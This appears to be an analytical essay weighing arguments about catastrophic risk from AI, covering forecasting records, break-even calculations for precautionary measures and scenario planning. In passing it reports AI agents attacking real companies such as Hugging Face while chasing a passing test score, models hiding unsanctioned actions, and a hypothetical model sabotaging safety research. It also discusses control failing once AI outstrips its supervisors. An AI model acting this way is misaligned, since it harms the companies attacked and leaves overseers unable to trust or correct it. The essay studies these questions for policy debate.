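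Both sets of figures can be right, because many people can each use a tool only briefly. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan hasn't given it authority over the patient. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to stories in which AI takes over most office work or people gradually hand over their decisions to it. It is a weaker objection to *AI 2027*, where the crucial events happen inside a company that uses its own models immediately. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic supports the AI Futures Project on this point, although faster research inside a company doesn't by itself give AI power outside it.

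### Whether control fails by default

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on much about misalignment. In a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody has solved alignment and that tests will often miss misaligned behaviour. They recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI can manage the danger. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail once AI is far more capable than the people supervising it.

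Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, even while it modified itself. This is a good argument against any guarantee of safety, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't make catastrophe likely. An annual risk of 0.1% would add up to about 10% over a century, while an annual risk of 0.001% would add up to only 0.1%. Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

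LeCun is optimistic partly because he expects countermeasures to appear after each breakthrough, as they have in the past. He argues that a personal AI assistant would filter out another AI's attempts to manipulate its owner, as email software filters spam. He also argues that nobody would keep a decisive lead, because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry. The last claim matters most, since a filter may not stop an attacker with a much better model. METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models account for much of its recent acceleration, so defenders may not always have the best systems. LeCun's historical examples also come from attacks that people survived and could learn from.

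Pinker objects that stories about an AI turning everything into paper clips confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The usual reply is that a machine doesn't need malice to kill people, an argument Singal attributes to the doomers in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, seem to have been pursuing a passing score, not power over anyone. Pinker does list AI agents without adequate restraints among the dangers he takes seriously, along with bioterrorism and cyber attacks, and he recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. He and Alexander disagree less about what to do than their letters suggest. Alexander also wants better safety research, but he would add an international agreement to slow AI down.

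The writer Richard Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, thinks people have misread the recent incidents, which he compares to crash tests on cars without seat belts, airbags or automatic brakes. A car that does badly in such a test may still be safe to drive. The comparison fits the tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had switched off the models' filters against misuse. But crash tests happen on a closed track, and several of the recent tests reached real companies because the barriers around them had failed. Those barriers are among the controls that optimists rely on.

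### Whether warnings will come in time

Hanania also argues that new technologies usually reveal their dangers quickly. Cars, railways and aeroplanes killed people soon after they came into use, which gave engineers and governments something to respond to. If AI is similar, smaller disasters should come well before an existential one.

Other dangers have taken longer to appear. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, but scientists only linked them to ozone loss in 1974. The danger would be even harder to detect in an AI system that behaves well while people can still stop it. This is the pessimists' central argument, and Yampolskiy adds that an existential failure, unlike a cyber attack, leaves no second chance.

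In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right the first time a system could take over, but disagreed that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. The main question is then how closely the early failures resemble the later danger. Developers can learn about cheating from agents that cheat on tests, but they may learn less from them about a system that hides a long-term plan.

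The events of 2026 provide some evidence on whether people notice warnings and act on them. Singal reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. The response afterwards was quicker. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow progress together, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, formerly of DeepMind, soon agreed.

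Agreeing to slow down is much easier than slowing down. About two months later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Researchers had been resigning over safety since at least 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and most of their warnings had far less effect than Jacob Coxon's. People who expect warnings to prevent a catastrophe need to explain why companies and governments would act on the right ones.

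### Who has to prove what

Some sceptics think people worried about AI catastrophe haven't made a case that needs refuting. The technologist Jerry Kaplan told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is in the same category as the possibility that aliens will land tomorrow. Kaplan doesn't dismiss the technology and has suggested that something like AGI may already exist. But his comparison leaves out that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, while no similar effort makes an alien landing more likely.

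Others object to the form of the argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single accepted text for them to answer. The complaint is fair, since a critic who refutes one version often hears that the real argument is elsewhere. But it applies less to Joe Carlsmith, who numbered his premises and gave each a probability, so a critic can say exactly which one is wrong.

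Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues more generally against long-range planning, because the unknowns multiply faster the further ahead people forecast. It favors working on harms researchers have already documented, such as the use of facial recognition to restrict people's freedom. But uncertainty about the distant future is not evidence that it will be safe. The argument is strongest against detailed plans for 2060 and weaker if the systems in question may arrive within a few years.

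Another way to shift the burden is to point to AI's benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the claim becomes much more plausible when "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". AI might help people develop vaccines or deflect asteroids, so slowing it down has dangers too.

Both claims can be true, so the size of each risk matters. If natural causes have a 1 in 87,000 chance of driving humans extinct each year, which is probably an overestimate, the risk over a century is about 0.1%. An AI that removed all of that risk would make extinction less likely overall only if its own chance of causing extinction over the century were below 0.1%. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on AI reducing human-made dangers, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war, or on benefits other than survival.

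Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, gives a better reason for scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He argues that predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years requires extraordinary evidence. That is a sound starting point, but if a much more capable kind of system does arrive, the claim that people will keep control of it is also a prediction about something unprecedented and needs evidence too.

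### What the two teams expected by 2029

The joint article by Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants from both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Both teams think AI will behave like a normal technology until it gets close to "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the results wouldn't be normal at all.

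Both teams expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They also expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently.

Some of this agreement no longer holds. The AI Futures Project now thinks that AI able to automate all white-collar work could well arrive before 2028. Williams also reports that an AI system produced a computer-checked proof in 2026 that appears to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. People can argue over whether a proof counts as science and how independent the system was, but the result casts at least some doubt on a prediction that both teams shared.

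The teams still disagree about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and other outside limits to hold it back. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This question is central to the disagreement, and outsiders can partly observe the answer if the companies publish what they know. But both teams agree that a rapid, secret jump in AI abilities would be dangerous, which makes Anthropic's redactions from METR's report more troubling.

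### Marketing, ideology and distraction

Many arguments about doom are about the people who predict it. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the doom story on everyone else. Technology companies present their products as the work of extraordinary minds, and the claim that AI is too powerful to be safe fits that picture. Ball is also dismayed that journalists assume the people who build AI know best. He has a point, because training a model doesn't make someone an expert on how governments would respond to a disaster.

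The narrower claim that the warnings are marketing is harder to defend. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings encourage politicians to call for pauses just when the companies need to grow quickly and sell shares to the public. An employee who speaks out may benefit more than the employer, through podcast appearances, book deals and new jobs. According to Mint's *AI race*, Anthropic mentioned "existential" concerns in the prospectus for its share sale. This is weak evidence either way, because companies list many unlikely dangers there to protect themselves from lawsuits.

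The history of these companies is also evidence against the marketing theory. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that two founders of DeepMind met at a lecture on safety, that OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders wanted to be safer than OpenAI. The founders had these fears before they had anything to sell. They may still have found the fears useful for attracting staff and investors, and they could be sincere but wrong.

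A related criticism is that worry about AI catastrophe resembles a faith. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on AGI to sitting through a service in someone else's church. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the arguments more systematically. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. For example, some papers assumed that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious, although a system could do harm without being conscious.

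These findings are a good reason not to trust a claim merely because a journal published it. They don't show that the best arguments are weak, because Bareis and colleagues excluded blogs, books and reports, where they say most of the debate takes place. They also ran their search in September 2024, before *AI 2027* and the incidents of 2026.

Bareis and colleagues also want attention to shift from extreme futures to how companies and governments use AI now. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a speech in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci similarly complained that people keep debating mass unemployment and human extinction while harms such as chatbot addiction get little discussion.

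Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but it didn't make them less worried about present harms. The distraction could still occur in parliaments, because legislators have limited time.

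Ananya Karanam of University College London and her colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and the answers were very different from the headlines about doom. But the survey is evidence of which risks researchers worry about most, not of how likely they think those risks are. Someone whose greatest worry is misinformation can still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

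Sceptics have motives too. People who want to build AI quickly benefit if the public believes that warnings of doom are wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin their essay by saying that critics accuse them of destroying the world. In late 2025, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quoted David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the Trump administration's AI chief, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

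### Which side has the better record

Williams thinks the people he affectionately calls crazy have the better record of predicting AI's abilities. Superforecasters, for example, underestimated AI's progress at the Mathematical Olympiad, giving it only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score by 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story of AI's development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

Some well-known sceptics have misjudged AI progress. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* describes email discussions in 2022 in which Pinker and the psychologist Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that such models couldn't add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that later versions would overcome these failures, and they did. Pinker now admits that he underestimated language models. In 2025, Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan said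 that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". That was premature at best, because a few disappointing months can't refute a forecast about the next several years.

Some fears and forecasts on the worried side have not been borne out either. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists older failures, including predictions that overpopulation or resource exhaustion would destroy civilisation.

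According to Palladium's history, popular fears of doom were absent in the early Industrial Revolution and again in the 1860s, when railways and mass production were changing daily life. How much people talk about doom therefore depends on more than the pace of technology, so the popularity of such talk today isn't good evidence of danger. Many of those who warned about nuclear war and pollution wanted people to prevent them. Where people did, the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

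People who worry about AI catastrophe have, overall, predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than those who don't, at least among the people whose predictions are easiest to find. But nobody has tallied a fair sample of predictions, and a writer can easily pick the best forecasts from one side and the worst from the other.

People who have been right about AI's abilities should be given only limited trust when they predict catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2040 and a 5% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a total of 1%. A worried person gives 90% and 50%, for a total of 45%. If the sceptic adopts the 90% because of the worried person's record on abilities, the sceptic's total rises to 4.5%. The remaining tenfold difference comes entirely from their estimates of whether superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, and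 neither has a record on that question.

A sceptic who underestimated AI progress might have to raise their estimate of catastrophic risk more if the same habit caused both estimates. Assuming that tomorrow will resemble today could lead someone to underestimate both, whereas misjudging the value of more computing power may have affected only their estimate of progress.

### Right about the direction, unsure about the speed

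Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He rejects the ideas that today's systems are only fancy autocomplete and that human abilities have some mysterious source that machines can't copy. He told Mounk in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us* that he expects AI to bring changes at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution in much less time. But he doubts that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, become superintelligent and transform the world almost at once.

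Still, he knows of no decisive argument against the more dramatic view, so sceptics have to accept that it could be right. He thinks the strongest objections concern only speed and scale. AI may improve itself more slowly than its boosters and critics expect, and superintelligence may be patchier and less powerful, but the general direction would be the same.

This position fits the evidence on capabilities better than outright dismissal or near-certainty does. But speed and scale matter to whether people survive. Developers could find and correct many failures if AI took thirty years to go from helping researchers to surpassing them, but they might correct very few if it took one year. Someone who agrees with Williams about the direction of AI could still put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%, because that direction doesn't determine whether AI systems will have harmful aims or whether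 people could stop them.

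## Deciding what to do while the probability is disputed

Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 50% may never agree, and governments can't wait for agreement before deciding whether to pay for tests of new AI models, restrict the models or leave the companies alone. For many of these decisions, governments only need to know whether the probability is high enough to make a measure worth taking.

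### The break-even probability

If a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, a measure that removes a share *r* of the risk saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average. The measure breaks even when that saving equals its cost, *C*, which happens at a probability of:

p* = C / (rL)

Suppose we count the loss as $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and a measure removes a tenth of the risk. The table applies these assumptions to two median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

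| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.5% | Saves $38 billion, so not worth it | Saves $300 billion, so worth it |
| $1 billion | 0.01% | Worth it | Worth it |

Although one forecaster's probability is eight times the other's, they agree about the cheap measure and disagree about the expensive one. Someone who opposes the cheap measure because of its cost would have to put the risk below one in 10,000 or dispute the other inputs.

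Those inputs deserve as much attention as the probability. If the measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even points rise to 5% and 0.1%, and both forecasters reject the expensive measure. If it instead removes a tenth of the risk and we value 8 billion lives at $1 million each, the expensive measure breaks even at about 0.006% and both accept it. People who seem to be arguing about P(doom) may really disagree about whether a measure would work or how to value a loss. The share *r* is especially hard to estimate, and few of the people who publish a probability of doom also publish an estimate of how much a given law would reduce it.

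The formula also shows how strong evidence must be to change a decision. The superforecaster would support the $50 billion measure after seeing evidence only 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The AI expert would drop the measure after seeing evidence about six times as likely if the danger isn't real as if it is.

### Three objections

Nick Bostrom wrote a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with many times the money. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named this problem "Pascal's mugging". The break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth taking, falls towards zero as the imagined loss grows,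 so a large enough loss can justify any precaution. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that RAND published in April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues likewise warn that comparing catastrophe with the cost of precautions can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending".

One reply is to set the size of the loss before evaluating any measures. If the loss is $100 trillion, removing the whole risk is worth at most $380 billion to the superforecaster, who puts it at 0.38%, and $3 trillion to the AI expert, who puts it at 3%. Each measure also leaves less risk for the next to remove. If each one costs $50 billion and removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the AI expert should pay for only the first eighteen. Another reply is that 0.38% is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and it rests on more than one man's promise. These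 replies don't help someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion and relies on the value of countless future lives. With an estimate that small, the chance of a mistake in the argument matters more than the estimate itself.

A measure may also create risks of its own. Sarma and colleagues list several ways in which early or badly designed regulation could do harm:

- It could favour large companies that can afford to comply.
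- It could concentrate power by restricting openly released models.
- It could weaken the use of AI for defence.
- It could discourage research that nobody will know they have missed.

They add that people give such costs too little weight beside a vivid disaster because the costs are spread out and delayed. If a measure adds a probability *q* of an equally large loss, its expected saving becomes (*rp* − *q*) × *L*. A measure that removes a tenth of the original risk but adds 0.1 percentage points of new risk would still help if the original risk is 3%, because it would remove 0.3 points. If the original risk is 0.38%, the measure would do more harm than good because it would remove only 0.038 points.

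Supporters of a measure can reply that leaving companies alone also has risks, and that the risks of both choices should be weighed in the same way. They are right, but this doesn't show which risk is larger. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer measures that a government can reverse if they turn out badly.

The third objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that a government that restricts people owes them reasons they can examine. A break-even calculation based on a disputed 3% probability doesn't meet that standard. Supporters of regulation can point to evidence about particular steps in a scenario, such as agents that attacked real companies during tests, and explain how a rule would have prevented the attacks. They can also start with measures that restrict little and produce evidence, such as access for outside testers.

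The companies currently control much of that evidence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated how much development was accelerating. Requiring companies to let outsiders check such reports needs much less justification than banning them from building a model, and it would help the public judge whether stronger rules are needed.

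### Plans that do tolerably in every scenario

Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed in the early 2000s, lets people choose a plan without agreeing on any probability. Analysts use a computer to test a plan against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and then change it. They want a plan that works tolerably well across these futures, even if another would do better in one of them. Shell's planners tested refineries in a similar way, using a handful of written futures.

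A small invented example compares three plans. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

| Plan | Slow progress | Fast progress, AI easy to control | Fast progress, AI hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Build testing and emergency powers | 5 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Halt development now | 40 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

A plan's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best plan for that scenario. If AI proves hard to control, for example, carrying on leads to a loss of 100 and a halt to a loss of 20, so carrying on has a regret of 80. The plan to build testing and emergency powers has the smallest worst-case regret, although it isn't the best plan in any scenario.

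The method shifts part of the argument from probabilities to which scenarios to list. Without the third scenario, carrying on has no regret. If the first two losses in the third scenario's column were 1,000 and 400, the method would favor halting development, however improbable that scenario was. Adding one extreme scenario can therefore decide the result, as in Pascal's mugging, so someone still has to judge which scenarios are credible enough to include.

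Governments and their advisers have begun to plan for AI in this way. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, sets out five futures built from six major uncertainties. The scenarios assume no new action by the British government, so officials can add a policy and see what it changes. GO-Science also says that the real future will contain elements of all five, so nobody should assign them probabilities that add up to 100%. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported on a January meeting of experts and members of Congress about warning signs and "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps worth taking whatever happens. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend measures to avoid disaster on any path to AGI, without trying to win the race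 or slow it.

### RAND's advice on using forecasts

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to handle unprepared. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as fairly robust signals but specific dates for AGI as weak ones, and they don't endorse any date. They also point out that a government can't learn from a 20% forecast whether its actions would change that probability. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how a particular treaty would change the risk. Good answers would supply the missing *r* in the break-even formula.

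Different policies should also wait for different evidence. The reviewers think security measures should respond to what models can do in tests, before companies release the models. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait for visible job losses, but governments need years to build the systems to deliver it.

The reviewers propose revising plans that assume AGI is far away if an AI system completes multi-week software projects on its own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against making the response to such indicators automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee.

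That caution is sensible, but a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. A government could commit to a review within 60 days and leave the outcome open. The reviewers also don't define "substantially automated", so it is unclear whether the term covers a company like Anthropic, where *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that AI still mainly assists people.

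Part of the review is also out of date. In early 2026 it described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity, but in July hundreds of agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. A yearly assessment is too slow for this subject, as the reviewers say.

They also concede that many of their recommended preparations won't be ready if AGI arrives within one to four years. So a plan can look robust across a table of scenarios and still fail in the one where people need it most.

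### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by having its supporters write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and keep asking what happens next. "Beat China to AGI", for example, leaves out what America would do with a one-year lead. Retraining programmes may have helped in earlier waves of automation, but they could fail if AI can also do the new jobs. A law that makes AI companies liable for damage might prevent some risky releases, but in *AI 2027* it would do little to help a committee that has to choose between using a suspect system and losing its lead.

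The test also involves checking whether everyone in the story acts in their own interest. If a treaty works only because no country tries to cheat, the story needs to include a reason why none does. The group found a gap of this kind in its own story when it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause. Much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so the group went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

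One reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often don't follow their country's interests. An author replied on AI Futures Project's blog that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour, but its supporters should give reasons to expect it. Another reader made the useful suggestion that every scenario should state who has the authority to stop a project and enforce the decision. Suppose a law requires outside testers to examine each new model, and they find that one has been sabotaging safety research. If the law gives nobody the power to stop the company from using the model internally, the testers' finding may not prevent a disaster.

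The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a detailed story can make its author too confident and too attached to one future. A good story is therefore a minimum standard for a policy, not a sufficient reason to adopt it. The group recommends checking that a policy would also work in other plausible worlds. For small measures, it suggests asking how contrived the story had to be for the measure to matter.

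### A fast 2027 and a slow one

After METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz applied a similar standard to timing. He thinks there is somewhat less than a 50% chance that an AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027, and says a plan that needs more time than that isn't a good plan. He also rejects plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't. Small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.

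This standard is hard to meet. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If AI advances quickly in 2027, countries might have to make that agreement before they could verify compliance. If progress is slow, a pause could become politically impossible to maintain after several years in which nothing alarming happened. A plan for both cases might begin with a short pause that expires unless a government renews it, and use that time to develop ways of verifying compliance.

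Individuals face the same problem. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggested that most people should work at a sustainable pace now and harder as the danger gets closer, while a few work as if it were imminent. The commenter made an exception for anyone who really believes there are less than two years left.

### Writing signposts in advance

Signposts are observations that a person agrees in advance will change their mind or plans. Each needs a date, a source that will settle whether it happened, and a statement of what would change. Without those, both sides can treat whatever happens as confirmation. These invented examples are for two readers, a worried one who starts at a probability of 3% and a sceptical one who starts at 0.38%.

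| Signpost | What the worried reader would change | What the sceptical reader would change |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 June 2027, outside assessors with access like METR's measure the pace of progress at a leading company again | Below 1.3 times the old rate, stop planning around a crisis in 2027 | Above 3 times, drop any plan that needs five years of warning |
| By 31 December 2027, independent testers report whether AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, 80% of the time and without help | If it can't, move the expected date of automated research back by at least a year | If it can, start preparing for automated research before 2030 |
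| By 31 December 2028, testers report whether models from three companies still hide unsanctioned actions when their tasks are solvable | If they don't, lower the estimate of catastrophe | If they do, raise it |

The first two signposts are about timing, and only the third provides much evidence about whether powerful AI would be dangerous. Suppose both readers agree that models would still hide such actions 60% of the time if the danger is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. A bad result would raise the sceptical reader's estimate from 0.38% to 0.76%, above the 0.5% at which the $50 billion measure breaks even. A clean result would lower the worried reader's estimate from 3% to 1.7%, and it would take four independent clean results to bring it below 0.5%. The worried reader should explain this beforehand, so that nobody mistakes continued support after one clean result for stubbornness.

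Even when a threshold is written in advance, someone has to declare that it has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read METR's report alongside the policy and thought the threshold had "already been crossed", but her view doesn't oblige Anthropic to act. Thresholds are more useful when they come with a named judge other than the company that would have to change its behaviour.

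Some alarming statements can't serve as signposts until the people making them define their terms. After METR's report, Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3–12 months. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others a gradual loss of influence. Without a definition, people could easily disagree twelve months later about whether the fear had come true.

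### Whether 2026 still looks like 2025

In a June 2025 essay on LessWrong, Valentine suggested that the community of people worried about AI should "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as it did in June 2025. Valentine compared the proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. The essay accepted that AI poses a real danger, but suggested that some of the alarm came from emotional distress and that two decades of frightening people into action had left many exhausted.

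A friend of Valentine's had compared the way people talk about the threat of AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but loops. On this view, AGI would always seem close, but its predicted date would keep moving later. Commenters objected that 2028 was too early for a test. One said that most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032–2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 wouldn't contradict them. Another pointed out that slow progress would be evidence about when superintelligence might arrive but not about how dangerous it would be.

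Valentine admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today", and the deadline is more than a year away, so nobody can say yet that the condition has been met or has failed for good. On the most natural reading, 2026 already looks very different from June 2025. AI agents have attacked real companies during tests, METR has found that development at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, and the heads of several AI companies have supported a slowdown. One commenter had expected language models to stall before 2028, if they hadn't already, but METR's figures so far are evidence against a stall.

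The Shepard tone comparison, in which the predicted date only ever moves later, was a fair description of part of this period. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, much as Valentine had predicted. But the dates then moved earlier again, and by November the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Increased alarm doesn't settle whether distress makes people overestimate the danger, because we would expect it both from anxious people and from people responding to real events. METR's measurements help separate the two explanations, since its own staff hadn't expected much acceleration. But the measurements are of how fast AI is improving, and the alarm is mostly about what AI will do.

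Valentine's test would be more useful in January 2028 if people on both sides rewrote it now. They could agree to reconsider their timelines if outside assessors find that progress has returned to its old rate, and to reconsider the danger if AI agents have stopped hiding unsanctioned actions. A community that is exhausted or has stopped listening to critics can change how it works without waiting for either result.
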